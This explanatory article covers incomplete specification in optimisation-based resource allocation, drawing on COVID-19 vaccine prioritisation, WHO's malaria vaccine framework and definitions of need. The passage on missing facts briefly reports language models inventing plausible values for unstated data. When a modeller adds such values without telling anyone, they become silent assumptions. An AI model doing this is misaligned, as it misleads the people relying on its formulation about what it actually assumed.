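# Incomplete problem specification in algorithmic resource allocation

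## What is missing when an allocation problem is incompletely specified?

Algorithmic resource allocation uses a computer procedure to decide who gets a share of something scarce, such as vaccines, donor organs, public housing or grant money. Most such procedures work by optimisation. People write a formula that scores how good an allocation is and list the limits it has to respect, and a program called a solver searches for the allocation that scores best. The solver requires an exact formula, but the people who run vaccine campaigns and housing offices mostly talk about fairness, urgency and need, and several formulas can fit the same words. A problem is incompletely specified when its statement fits two or more mathematical formulations, which may give the resource to different people.

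In a hypothetical case, a health agency has 1,000 courses of a treatment, one per person, and its director tells the analysts to "use these 1,000 courses where they are most needed". Three districts have a total of 2,000 eligible people, so half will go without. The agency has decent estimates of the treatment's effect in each district.

| District | Eligible people | Cases averted per 100 courses | Deaths averted per 100 courses | General health |
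|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | Middle |
| B | 600 | 6 | 2 | Best |
| C | 400 | 10 | 1.5 | Worst |

The columns of the table support different priorities, depending on what "need" means. If need means the illness a course can prevent, A comes first. If it means the deaths a course can prevent, B does. If the neediest people are those in the worst health, C does. All three are ordinary uses of the word. Even if the agency measured every figure precisely, the analyst would still not know which meaning to use, or where to send the first courses.

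### The parts of an optimisation problem

AMPL's *Mathematical Optimization*, an online textbook chapter, divides an optimisation model into three parts. The decision variables are the choices to be made, which here are x courses for district A, y for B and z for C. The objective function is the quantity to be maximised or minimised. The constraints are conditions on the allocation, and the allocations that meet all of them make up the feasible region. *OptiAgent* (2026), which describes a group of language models that write optimisation models together, also lists parameters, meaning the known data. In the example, these are the 1,000 courses, the numbers of eligible people and the rates in the table.

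Put together, the agency's problem looks like this:

maximise f(x, y, z)

subject to x + y + z ≤ 1,000, with x from 0 to 1,000, y from 0 to 600, z from 0 to 400, all whole numbers.

The analyst can fill in everything except f. Under the constraints, B can receive 0 to 600 courses and C can receive 0 to 400, with the rest going to A. That leaves 601 × 401 = 241,001 ways to allocate all 1,000 courses, and the director's instruction does not specify which one to choose.

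The list of constraints may also be incomplete. For example, the agency may have always given every district something, but nobody mentioned this custom. If the custom is a hard constraint, no allocation may break it. If it is a soft constraint, an allocation may break it for a stated penalty in the objective function, so leaving out the custom can make the objective function incomplete too.

University scholarships provide a real example of a missing objective. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how big a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol and spends its aid accordingly. They quote a calculation in which the university takes a $20,000 scholarship, enough at some schools to pay a needy student's full tuition, and splits it into four awards for wealthier applicants. Those four pay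 the remaining tuition and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The arithmetic is correct, but "spend the aid budget well" could equally mean enrolling the most diverse student body that reaches a given graduation rate. A university with that objective would probably give the aid to different applicants.

### When is a statement complete?

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, offer a formal test for incompleteness. They study language models that turn plain-language business requests into optimisation models, and they built a benchmark, OR-Clarify, to measure whether the language models ask about what is missing. Under their test, a problem statement is incomplete if any two plausible ways of filling in what it leaves open produce different formulations.

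In symbols, let P be the problem statement, B(P) the set of plausible completions of it, and c any one of those completions. Let φ(P, c) be the structure of the formulation that results from completing P with c: its objective, its constraints and its decision variables. Then P is complete exactly when

|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1

where the bars count the distinct members of the set. A count above 1 means that P is incomplete. For the agency, B(P) contains at least "need means preventable cases", "need means preventable deaths" and "need means poor general health". Each produces its own objective function, so the count is at least 3.

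Omissions that make no difference don't count under this test. Ge and colleagues give the example of a factory with 15,000 production hours available, which is clearly an upper limit even if the problem doesn't say so. But a demand for 1,000 units needs more detail, because requiring the factory to meet it exactly and allowing it to deliver some units late produce different models.

In one respect the test is too lenient for allocation work. Suppose the director clarifies that both cases and deaths count, and that a death counts for more. The objective becomes

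f = cases averted + λ × deaths averted

where λ, the trade-off rate, is the number of averted cases that the agency judges as valuable as one averted death. Every completion now has the same structure, so on a strict reading the statement passes. Yet the analyst still has no value for λ, and a low one favours the district where courses prevent the most illness while a high one favours the district where they prevent the most deaths. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, work on exactly this situation, in which the description fixes the structure and only numbers are missing. They warn that a plausible guess can still yield code that runs, and a recommendation that answers a different problem from the one the user had in mind.

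*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It considers every candidate specification that a description allows, including numerical values, and counts equivalent formulations once. A gap is recoverable from the description only if every candidate implies the same correction. If a planner gives a budget of "approximately 80", for example, somebody will have to ask for the exact total unless it appears elsewhere in the description. The broader definition seems right for allocation, because a patient who misses out is equally badly off whether the invented part was λ or the objective.

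In another respect, the test is too strict, because different formulations sometimes recommend the same allocation. Incompleteness causes harm when the resource is scarce, but if the agency had 2,000 courses, everyone eligible would get one however the analyst interpreted "need", and the request would still fail the test.

In practice, nobody has a mechanical way to list B(P). An analyst who has only thought about case numbers will come up with a single completion, count one formulation and declare the statement complete. The test defines completeness well enough, but it doesn't reveal overlooked possibilities. Ge and colleagues note that even when their own software's running list of open questions is empty, this does not establish that the formulation is complete.

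### Four kinds of gap

In Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a simulated user can answer every relevant question. This is reasonable for many business problems. For example, someone at a courier firm knows whether the van has to return to the depot. A public agency cannot assume that someone has every answer, because information can be missing from its model for at least four reasons, and asking the director will address only some of them.

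The simplest kind of missing information is a fact that nobody has looked up. She and colleagues describe a production planner who reports the factory's regular working hours but forgets the overtime already scheduled. The model then recommends outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself. The model is valid and correctly solved, but its capacity figure is wrong. The health agency could make the same mistake if some of the people on C's eligibility list had already received the treatment elsewhere. The remedy is to check the fact, though it can be tempting to invent a plausible value instead, which language models do well. *OptiMind* (2025), which describes a project to train small language models to write optimisation models, reports a test problem that gave the cost of assigning an aircraft to each of two routes, followed by "and so on". OpenAI's reasoning models filled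 in reasonable-looking values for the rest. Such a value becomes a silent assumption when the modeller adds it without telling anyone.

An unstated priority needs a different remedy. The director may have already decided that saving lives comes first and left this out because it seemed too obvious to write down. No register or survey of the districts contains that view, so the analyst has to ask for it. *OptiMind* also includes a facility placement problem whose stated goal was to minimise costs and maximise the area covered. More coverage generally costs more, so the problem has no answer until somebody says how much coverage is worth. The researchers inspected such problems and corrected the text themselves, which is fine for a set of exercises. An agency that let its analyst do the same would be letting the analyst decide its priorities, probably without noticing.

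Asking people what they want does not settle the problem when they disagree. The director might want to prevent as many deaths as possible, while the health officer for district C might think that people in the worst health should come first, even if that prevents fewer deaths. Both have seen the table and stated their views clearly, so asking again would produce the same answers. Asking only the director would leave the dispute out of the model without resolving it. The agency lacks a procedure that both sides will accept, such as a negotiation, a vote, or a ruling by someone with a recognised right to decide. Under guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, analysts score a problem separately for how far people agree on the knowledge required and how far they agree on norms and values. If both scores are low, the guidance classes the problem as unstructured and recommends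 public debate and conflict management. Separate scores are useful because people can easily mistake a disagreement about values for one about evidence, and so commission another study.

Finally, a question about priorities may have no determinate answer. The director might think hard about how many averted cases are worth one averted death and find that no particular number seems right. *Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) uses the term "ethical uncertainty" for being unable to assign precise values to outcomes, and treats it as different in kind from uncertainty about the facts, which a probability can express. A director under pressure to give a number will probably give one anyway, and the analyst will not be able to tell it from a considered judgement.

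The first diagnosis is provisional because these conditions can turn into one another. An analyst who asks about an unstated priority may discover that the director and the deputy have been working from opposite assumptions for years. Some disputes about priorities shrink once somebody looks up a fact and finds, for example, that one side had badly overestimated the deaths at stake.

### Solving the wrong problem

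Statisticians have long had a name for this general failure, the error of the third kind. Hypothesis testing recognises two kinds of error, roughly a false alarm and a missed effect. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added a third: "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of its cases, an engineer measuring particles for a corrosion study showed a statistician a column of particle sizes, explained that the method could not detect anything below 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician was busy and handed over a paper on truncated normal distributions, which answers that question. But the engineer had chosen the diameters in the column and measured the percentage of particles larger than each, so the column was not a sample of particles and called for a different method. The mistake came to light only because one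 of the computed figures fell far outside the range of a table in the paper.

Kimball attributed such errors to poor communication on both sides and thought that patient questioning would prevent most of them. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* places more blame on statisticians, arguing that many skip the work of finding out what researchers need to know and pursue a mathematically tractable alternative. If that is right, better communication is only part of the solution, because the analyst has a motive to interpret the question as an easier one.

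Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, tried to make the idea exact. They defined the error as the probability of having solved a different problem from the one that needed solving, and proposed to study it by tracking how the value of a situation changes with the description of the problem. Their approach is a recognisable precursor of the completeness test, but it compares alternative representations instead of completions. They also assumed that one of the representations is right.

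Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team working on a car-loan project. They found that the team kept renegotiating what the problem was, rarely with explicit attention to ethics. Although this was only one team in one company, it suggests that a client often has no finished problem to communicate, however patiently the consultant asks.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, had already made a much stronger claim about public policy. They used the name "wicked problems" for social planning problems in which people dispute both how to state the problem and how to solve it. They argued that a pluralistic society has "no objective definition of equity", and that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". That last clause still allows the agency's analyst to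 find the best allocation for a declared goal under declared limits, and the agency does have to distribute the courses. But the result is optimal only relative to that goal, so the health officer for district C can accept the whole calculation and still reject the allocation.

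## How does the choice of objective change who receives the resource?

The health agency's analyst can see how much the allocation depends on the missing objective by trying several objectives and comparing the results. The four below are all reasonable interpretations of "where they are most needed", and all use the same district figures.

Suppose the agency wants to avert as many cases as possible. A course averts 0.20 cases in A, 0.10 in C and 0.06 in B. Within a district, each course is equally effective, so the solver gives courses first to the district where each one averts the most cases. A has 1,000 eligible people, enough to use every course, so it gets them all. If the agency instead wants to avert as many deaths as possible, the order of priority becomes B, C, A. B gets 600 courses, C gets the other 400, and A gets none.

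The agency might care about something other than total cases or deaths. It could aim to cover the same proportion of eligible people in every district, which here is half, by minimizing the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered districts. The analyst would also have to require the agency to use all 1,000 courses, because giving out none would close the gap too. Or the agency could start with the district in the worst general health, if it accepts that as a measure of need. C would then get 400 courses and A the other 600.

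| Objective | Courses for A | Courses for B | Courses for C | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest cases | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 5 |
| Fewest deaths | 0 | 600 | 400 | 76 | 18 |
| Equal coverage | 500 | 300 | 200 | 138 | 11.5 |
| Worst general health first | 600 | 0 | 400 | 160 | 9 |

Changing the objective from minimizing cases to minimizing deaths averts 13 more deaths but 124 fewer cases. No one who gets a course under the first objective gets one under the second.

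Someone who cared only about cases and deaths would reject both of the last two plans. Sending 715 courses to A, 285 to B and none to C would avert 160.1 cases and about 9.3 deaths, which is slightly better on both counts than starting with the worst general health. Similarly, sending 558 courses to A and 442 to B would do slightly better on both counts than equal coverage. The original two plans therefore make sense only if it matters who benefits, as well as how much illness and death the agency prevents.

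### Infections or deaths?

The numbers in the example are invented, but COVID-19 vaccination produced much the same conflict between objectives with real data. Younger adults meet more people and pass on most of the infections, while the risk of dying from an infection rises steeply with age. Vaccinating an 80-year-old therefore mostly protects that person, while vaccinating a 30-year-old mostly protects the people they would otherwise have infected, which epidemiologists call indirect protection.

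*Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt et al., 2021) compares five vaccination strategies: prioritizing people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults aged 20 and over, or adults aged 60 and over, or giving no age group priority. The model simulates a year in which people in each age group move through four states (susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered), using estimates of how often people of different ages meet. In the main simulations, the vaccine was 90% effective, and 0.2% of the population received it each day until a supply for 1% to 50% of the population ran out. At most 70% of any age group would take it.

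Vaccinating people aged 20 to 49 first gave the fewest infections at every level of transmission tested, but when transmission was high, vaccinating people aged 60 and over first gave the fewest deaths. The measure of transmission was the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In the United States, the result for deaths held for R0 from 1.3 to 2.0, the highest value tested. At an R0 of 1.5, it also held in the other countries modelled, including India and Belgium.

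A Dutch algorithm shows how small the difference between the two objectives can be on paper. In Miura, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, the first step is to decide the objective. If it is to minimise infections, the algorithm gives each age group i a weight, yᵢ, which estimates how much vaccinating one more person in that group would reduce new infections. If the objective is to minimise deaths, the weight becomes

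μᵢ × yᵢ

where μᵢ is the proportion of infected people in the group who die. The next course of vaccine goes to the group with the largest weight. The algorithm then recalculates the weights and repeats the process until the stock runs out. Adding μᵢ is the only change, but μᵢ is so much higher in old age that it reverses much of the queue.

Miura and colleagues applied the algorithm to Dutch data from October 2020, with enough vaccine for 80% of the population. To minimise infections, it vaccinated several age groups in parallel and gave some of the most effective vaccines to people in their twenties. To minimise deaths, it finished vaccinating the over-60s before starting on anyone younger. They scored each plan on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The plan for fewest infections was inefficient at preventing deaths, and the plans for fewest admissions and fewest deaths were inefficient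 at preventing infections. These differences were largest early on, when supply was shortest. In a variant with a different mix of vaccines, all three plans had prevented nearly the same number of infections by the time the stock ran out.

The actual Dutch programme vaccinated people from old to young, like the plan for fewest deaths. This was consistent with its official aim. According to NL Times' *Elderly, vulnerable people should be first in line for Covid vaccine* (2020), the country's Health Council had advised the government to focus on reducing serious illness and deaths. If the Council had focused on reducing infections instead, the same data would have supported a different order.

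### How Norway chose its objective

Before any COVID-19 vaccine doses arrived, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health asked a group of outside experts to set goals for the country's vaccination programme. *Priority setting of COVID-19 vaccines in Norway* (Feiring and Solberg, 2021) is an insider account of the process, since Feiring was one of the group's six members and Solberg worked in its secretariat. The members were academics with backgrounds in medicine, philosophy and political science, and they met in autumn 2020. According to the Institute's *Advice on priority groups for coronavirus vaccination in Norway*, they agreed on values first, then goals, and only then priority groups. They ranked five goals in this order: preventing deaths, preventing severe illness, keeping vital services and infrastructure running, protecting jobs and the economy, and reopening society.

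Even the first goal left open whether to count lives saved or years of life saved. The second measure gives more weight to preventing the death of a young person. The members disagreed but settled on lives, partly because people would understand the measure easily and modellers could work with it. They also expected both measures to rank the groups in much the same order, because an infection was so much more likely to kill an old person. They proposed switching to life years if that later proved to produce a much greater health benefit. This seems a sensible way to handle the disagreement, since they had less reason to resolve it if both measures led to nearly the same queue.

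Even with an objective chosen, the order of vaccination depended on how well the vaccines would stop transmission, which nobody yet knew. King's College London's *Who should get the COVID-19 vaccine first?* explains that, without better evidence, the group assumed the most effective strategy would be to protect the people at highest risk of death first. It describes this as an empirical assumption that new knowledge could overturn.

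The economist Steinar Holden also publicly opposed the objective itself, arguing in the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* that the programme should aim to reduce all the harm from the pandemic, not only illness. On that view, lost freedom and income under lockdown count too, so a plan that lets society reopen sooner might be better even if it prevents fewer deaths.

In *Modeling geographic vaccination strategies for COVID-19 in Norway*, Chan, Rø and colleagues (2024) later estimated how much difference the objective made. They simulated the first seven months of 2021 with two models, one of 5.4 million individuals and one of groups defined by age, health risk and area. In both, each municipality vaccinated its residents roughly from oldest to youngest. The researchers varied how many extra doses went to municipalities with high transmission, and compared the results with those of a plan that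 gave no area priority.

| Objective | Model | Extra doses for favoured areas | Population in favoured areas | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest infections | Individuals | 300% | 23.7% | 10 more |
| Fewest infections | Groups | 300% | 23.7% | 29 more |
| Fewest deaths | Individuals | 100% | 33.4% | 20 fewer |
| Fewest deaths | Groups | 70% | 30.1% | 15 fewer |

In both models, the plan to minimize infections reduced them by about 16% but increased deaths. Oslo and the areas around it received four times the usual number of doses, so they soon moved on to younger adults while old people elsewhere were still waiting. The size of the increase in deaths differed considerably between the models. Both models also assume that restrictions would have been the same under every plan, which is doubtful if some regions had suffered large outbreaks.

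The best plans for reducing hospital admissions were close or identical to the plan for fewest infections. Most people admitted to hospital in Norway were between 50 and 70, while the average age of those who died was over 80. The ethics group's first two goals, reducing deaths and reducing severe illness, therefore required different plans, so the group's ranking of them mattered. Norway introduced a moderate area priority in March 2021 and a stronger one in May, after the main wave of infections. Chan and colleagues estimate that this policy made almost no difference to any outcome.

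### Which objectives did modellers choose?

Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka (2024), in *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 94 modelling studies of COVID-19 vaccine allocation. Many studies considered more than one objective. In 80 of them, an objective was to minimise deaths; in 56, infections or cases; in 22, hospital admissions; and in 10, years of life lost. Only six used measures that combine length of life with quality of life or disability. Equity and economic objectives appear in the review only among the less common ones.

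The conflict between reducing infections and reducing deaths was common in these studies, but not universal. Of the 48 that gave an age priority for reducing infections, 41 put younger people first. For deaths, 47 of 70 put older or vulnerable people first regardless of the setting or assumptions, while the other 23 found some circumstances in which starting with younger people would save more lives. *Models of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation* (Saadi, Chi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier review of 43 studies, found the same general pattern, with ten exceptions for deaths. Most of the exceptions favoured people with many contacts. In one exception, the modellers assumed that vaccinating the vulnerable group would take as long as vaccinating the much larger rest of the population, which makes starting with the vulnerable look slow.

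These counts show what modellers studied and are not evidence of what the public wanted. Modellers probably chose some objectives partly because they were easy to measure. The Norwegian group, for example, ruled out quality-adjusted life years because it lacked the data. But an objective can be hard to measure and still matter. The philosophy paper *Must We Vaccinate the Most Vulnerable?* points out that minimising deaths need not be the best way to improve a population's health, since young people who are unlikely to die of COVID-19 can still suffer badly from long COVID. A model that counts only deaths leaves out the benefit of preventing long COVID.

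The few models that include equity suggest that it doesn't always conflict with saving lives. Gonzalez-Parra and colleagues describe a US model, divided by age and race, in which reducing inequity conflicted with reducing the burden of disease when vaccine was very scarce, such as when there was enough for 10% of the population. With enough for 30% or more, a single plan could minimize both deaths and inequity.

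However, the result depends on how the modeller defines equity. In *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling*, Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025) divided a population based on Melbourne's into people under 70 and people aged 70 or over. One of their objectives was to equalise the two groups' days in hospital per person due to infection. With R0 at 3.4, to represent the Omicron variant, vaccinating everybody gave both the most equal result and the fewest total hospital days. With R0 at 9, the most equal plan was to vaccinate all the older group and none of the younger one, even though the model had enough vaccine for everyone. Leaving the younger group unvaccinated made more of them seriously ill, which narrowed the gap in hospital days between the groups.

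Philosophers call this "levelling down", and the same flaw lets the health agency achieve equal coverage by treating nobody. Zarebski and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme objective, and the problem disappeared once total hospital days had even 5% of the weight. Still, an agency that asks only for "equity" has not fully specified its objective.

### When do the objectives agree?

In some epidemics, the same people should be vaccinated first whether the goal is to minimise infections or deaths. Bubar and colleagues found that when R0 was 1.2 or lower, vaccinating ages 20 to 49 first minimised both. An epidemic that is barely growing needs only a little more immunity to start shrinking, and older people are then safer because fewer people can infect them. But starting with older people led to only slightly more deaths, so if a government unsure about R0 did that, few additional people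 would die.

The conflict can also shrink when a model describes people in more detail. Buckner, Chowell and Springborn (2021), in *Dynamic prioritization of COVID-19 vaccines when social distancing is limited*, modeled essential workers, who could not work from home, separately from other adults of the same age, and let the priorities change every month for six months. Their best plans improved the chosen outcome by about 31% to 40% compared with giving out doses without targeting. In their main scenario, essential workers were a high priority whether the objective was to minimize deaths, years of life lost or infections.

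When the researchers ignored occupation or kept the priorities fixed, the plan for fewest deaths still prevented almost as many deaths, but it did 9 to 18 percentage points worse on infections and years of life lost. This is probably because some people are both exposed and vulnerable. A 58-year-old bus driver meets many people and has a fairly high risk of dying if infected, but a model that uses only age groups the driver with 58-year-olds who work from home. Part of the apparent conflict between objectives therefore came from the categories in the model. The health agency's table could have the same problem, since it gives only one average for each district. If the agency could identify people in A for whom a course would avert both many cases and many deaths, it could serve them first under either objective. Some conflict would probably remain. In Buckner and colleagues' results, the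 plan for fewest infections still led to substantially more deaths than the plan for fewest deaths.

Equal shares can be efficient too. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* (Hogan, Winskill and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of distributing two billion doses among countries and concluded that allocating them by population size was both efficient and equitable. But in the running example, equal coverage averts 6.5 fewer deaths than the best plan. One likely reason is that every country can vaccinate its oldest residents first, so the first doses do a lot of good everywhere and later ones do less, whereas in the example the last course in a district is worth as much as the first.

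### What can a model settle?

A government can use a model to estimate roughly how much pursuing each objective would set back the others, and to check whether two objectives lead to the same queue, but it cannot use the model to choose the objective. This is easy to miss when the objective seems obvious. The committee that advises the UK government on vaccination stated that mathematical modelling indicated older adults should be a high priority, provided that a vaccine was safe and effective for them. The bioethics paper *Queue questions* calls this "ethical language disguised as scientific". The criticism is fair, since the conclusion also depends on the premise that preventing deaths matters most. If the aim is to minimise infections, the same kind of modelling usually puts younger adults first. Many people would accept the committee's premise, but Holden's objection and the Norwegian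 group's disagreement over life years show that informed people can hold other views. *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* recommends that modellers make such values explicit and work with ethicists and the affected communities.

Some considerations are also hard to express as outcomes. Zarebski and colleagues note that their method leaves out the population's preferences, whether coercion would be justified to reach a vaccination target, and whether the decision process was transparent and accountable. Feiring and Solberg thought that growing reliance on modelling results that most people would not expect was making the Norwegian debate about priorities less transparent. For example, they report that the Institute's modelling found the vaccine to be most beneficial in regions with either particularly low or particularly high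 transmission.

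## What counts as need, and what happens when a proxy stands in for it?

The health agency's director could try to avoid choosing between objectives by defining need more carefully. Health economists and social policy researchers have proposed several definitions, but the choice of definition can also change who receives the courses.

In everyday speech, needing treatment most often means being the sickest. Many health economists instead define need as capacity to benefit, meaning how much better off the treatment would make someone. In the agency's table, the general health column measures illness, while the columns for cases and deaths averted measure capacity to benefit.

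Suppose the agency has one course left and two people in district C are eligible for it. Without treatment, Ana has a 40% chance of dying within a year and Ben has a 10% chance. The course would cut Ana's risk to 38% and Ben's to 4%. Ana is much sicker, but Ben's risk would fall by three times as many percentage points. If the course could not help Ana at all, she would have no capacity to benefit and so, in this sense, no need for it. She might still badly need something else, such as pain relief.

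The economists Culyer and Wagstaff (1993), in *Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, found both definitions inadequate. Illness is a poor guide to who should get a treatment that may not work, and capacity to benefit does not show how much of a resource someone requires. They defined need as the amount of resources required to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit. This definition is useful for setting a budget, but it does not help the agency choose between Ana and Ben, who each need one course when only one is available.

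Need also depends on who judges it, and *A Taxonomy of Social Need* (Bradshaw, 1972) distinguishes four kinds. Normative need is what experts find when they compare people's situations with a standard. Felt need is what people want, and expressed need is what they act on, for example by joining a waiting list. People have comparative need if they lack a service that others with the same characteristics already receive. The agency could find normative need in its doctors' assessments, felt need in a survey and expressed need in the queue at the clinic. The queue is the easiest to count, but it leaves out anyone who cannot get to the clinic.

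The choice of definition also affects how funders divide money between countries. In 2013, staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its malaria advisers how to do this when there was not enough for everyone. As Abdulla, Alonso and colleagues (2013) report in *Malaria Policy Advisory Committee to the WHO*, the staff presented five options:

- give equal amounts of money per person at risk
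- provide equal access to malaria interventions
- allocate funds according to the burden of disease, such as the number of deaths
- save as many lives as possible
- make health as equal as possible.

Allocating by burden treats need as present illness, while allocating to save the most lives treats it as capacity to benefit. The advisers chose to maximise health gains, and thought this would generally mean giving priority to the places with the highest death rates. It often does, since those places have the most deaths to prevent, but Ana and Ben show that it doesn't have to. The advisers themselves identified an exception when they asked funders to keep paying for malaria control in places where it had already reduced the disease but where malaria could easily return. Such places have little present illness, but could have much more if malaria control stopped.

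### Measuring need in a population

An agency that serves thousands of people usually estimates epidemiological need, which is need inferred from statistics about a disease in each area. The main statistics are prevalence (the proportion of people who have the disease at a given time), incidence (the number of new cases over a period), severity (how ill people become) and mortality (how many die). These measures can rank areas differently, since a mild infection may be very common and kill almost nobody.

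*Subnational tailoring of malaria interventions to prioritize the malaria response in Guinea* (Diallo, Diallo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Guinea's national malaria programme mapped 33 health districts outside the capital to plan its work for 2024 to 2026. The programme started with cases reported by health facilities, but these miss people who do not go to a public clinic. In a 2021 survey, the proportion who sought care for fever in the public sector ranged from about 40% to 69% across regions. Before any correction, only two districts had more than 300 cases per 1,000 people in 2022. After the researchers corrected for gaps in testing and reporting and for care sought elsewhere, 16 did. The programme doubted that regional survey figures were accurate for individual districts, so it left out the correction for care-seeking and accepted that its estimates were probably too low.

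The choice of indicator mattered even more. WHO counts malaria transmission as moderate or high if there are more than about 250 cases per 1,000 people a year, or if at least about 10% of children carry the parasite. By the programme's estimates, three of the 33 districts reached the case threshold and 29 reached the parasite threshold.

Deaths were harder to measure, because many people die of malaria without the health system recording it. The programme instead used modelled estimates of child deaths from all causes in 2017, and assumed that malaria deaths were highest in the same places. The combined indicators put the district of N'zérékoré at low risk. The planning team knew that the district's clinic data were unreliable and moved it to the highest risk group by hand. Diallo and colleagues note that a fully automatic process would have left it misclassified.

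The places with the greatest need can also have the poorest data. Abdulla and colleagues reported that 41 of the 99 countries with malaria could not supply good enough data to show whether cases were rising or falling. Those 41 had an estimated 85% of the world's cases. A funder that relied on reported cases would tend to underestimate need where malaria was worst.

The size of the areas on the map also affects the result, since an average can hide large differences. In the estimates behind WHO's *Framework for the allocation of limited malaria vaccine supply* (2022), about half of births in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were in districts with the greatest need, while about one in seven were in districts with the lowest category of need or too little malaria to qualify. A single national figure would assign the same level of need to all these children. Using smaller areas avoids this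 problem but leaves less data for each one. Guinea's surveys produced only regional figures, so the district figures had to come from models.

### How WHO shared out a scarce malaria vaccine

WHO published its framework when it expected the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, to be scarce for several years. More than 25 million children are born each year in places with moderate or high transmission, and each needs at least four doses. Sixteen advisers, most of them from African countries with malaria, worked out the principles.

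They put greatest need first and measured it with two indicators. One is the proportion of children who carry *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes almost all malaria deaths. The other is the proportion of children who die of any cause before the age of five, which also reflects weak health systems and long-standing injustice. WHO divided each indicator into four bands and sorted the combinations into five categories of need. As Diallo and colleagues describe the thresholds, an area is in category 1, the neediest, if it meets either of these conditions:

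- at least 20% of children carry the parasite and at least 9.5% die before the age of five
- at least 40% carry the parasite and at least 7.5% die before the age of five.

(They print the death rates as deaths per 1,000 births, but WHO's framework uses percentages.)

Category 1 areas come before all others. If there is not enough vaccine for all of them, the country where fewer children drop out between two routine childhood vaccinations goes first, because one or two doses of RTS,S give little protection. If countries are still tied, priority goes to one that took part in the vaccine's clinical trials. At first, no country was to receive more than about 20% of the supply while others had unmet requests for category 1 areas.

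In 2013, WHO's advisers had made health gains the guiding principle. The 2022 framework uses them mainly to break ties between places with similar need. WHO acknowledges a tension here, since the neediest areas may be the least able to deliver all the doses. A formula from Amimo (2024), in *Malaria vaccination*, shows how the two principles can conflict. The number of doses it takes to prevent one case is

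d × (1 + w) / (i × e)

where d is the number of doses per child, w is the wastage rate, i is the yearly number of cases per unvaccinated person, and e is the vaccine's efficacy. Suppose that d is 4 and e is 0.75. An area with 0.4 cases per person and 50% wastage would use 20 doses to prevent a case. An area with 0.3 cases per person and 5% wastage would use about 19. The area with more malaria has the greater need, but a dose does slightly more good in the other one.

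Factors other than the index also shaped the allocation. UNICEF's *18 million doses of first ever malaria vaccine allocated* reports that 12 African countries were to share the first 18 million doses, which had to last from 2023 to 2025. WHO estimated that vaccinating every child in category 1 areas would take 31.7 million doses a year. Osoro, Ochodo and colleagues (2024), in *Policy uptake and implementation of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine*, report that Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, which had piloted the vaccine, needed 6.9 million of the 18 million doses to expand their programmes. In WHO's table, Kenya and Malawi have no births in category 1 areas and Ghana has only 10,000 a year. Osoro and colleagues call the priority given to these three countries contentious because other countries had more disease. WHO's reasons for it, which included fairness to communities that had gone without the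 vaccine as comparison areas during the pilot, have little to do with need as the index measures it.

Nigeria had more births in category 1 areas than any other country, about 2.8 million a year, yet Amimo notes that it was not approved for a share of the first allocation. A government had to apply for the vaccine and pass a review before its children's need could count. In Bradshaw's terms, the framework measured normative need, but that need affected the allocation only after a government had expressed it.

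Amimo also criticises the index for using a single year of data for each indicator, 2019 for parasites and 2015 for child deaths. The child death figures were therefore eight to ten years old by the time children received the vaccine. The index also left out resistance to malaria drugs and insecticides, which can make the disease worse in one of two places that once looked identical. Even if the right country receives the doses, corruption and weak institutions may keep them from the children at highest risk.

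Another weakness is that the index can leave too many candidates, as it did in Guinea. When the country's programme applied the thresholds, 26 of the 33 districts were in category 1, but Guinea could get at most a million doses, enough for about 250,000 children. The programme planned to favour districts where few children dropped out of routine vaccination, but the data were too poor. It instead chose five districts for their high incidence, their spread across the regions and their existing status as priorities, which are sensible criteria but not the ones in the framework.

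There are good reasons to keep such an index simple. WHO needed indicators it could compare between countries, and it did not want a country to miss out on vaccine because it lacked local data. Modelled estimates of both indicators were available across Africa. Amimo's proposal to add drug resistance would probably make the index more accurate where laboratories track resistance well, but would add guesswork elsewhere. Guinea couldn't even use the drop-out rate, so a more detailed index might not have helped it much. Updating the old figures would be an easier improvement.

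WHO no longer uses the framework. In a paper for its malaria advisers, WHO (2024) said it would stop because a second vaccine, R21, was expected to end the shortage. WHO's *Malaria vaccines (RTS,S and R21)*, an undated page with figures for deaths in 2024, lists 25 countries that now offer a malaria vaccine. There is enough vaccine to meet demand, but most of these countries lack the funding to vaccinate as many children as they planned, so they still have to decide which areas go first.

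### When health costs stood in for health

WHO's indicators were imperfect measures of need, but they did measure infection and death. Sometimes the proxy is further removed from what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year.

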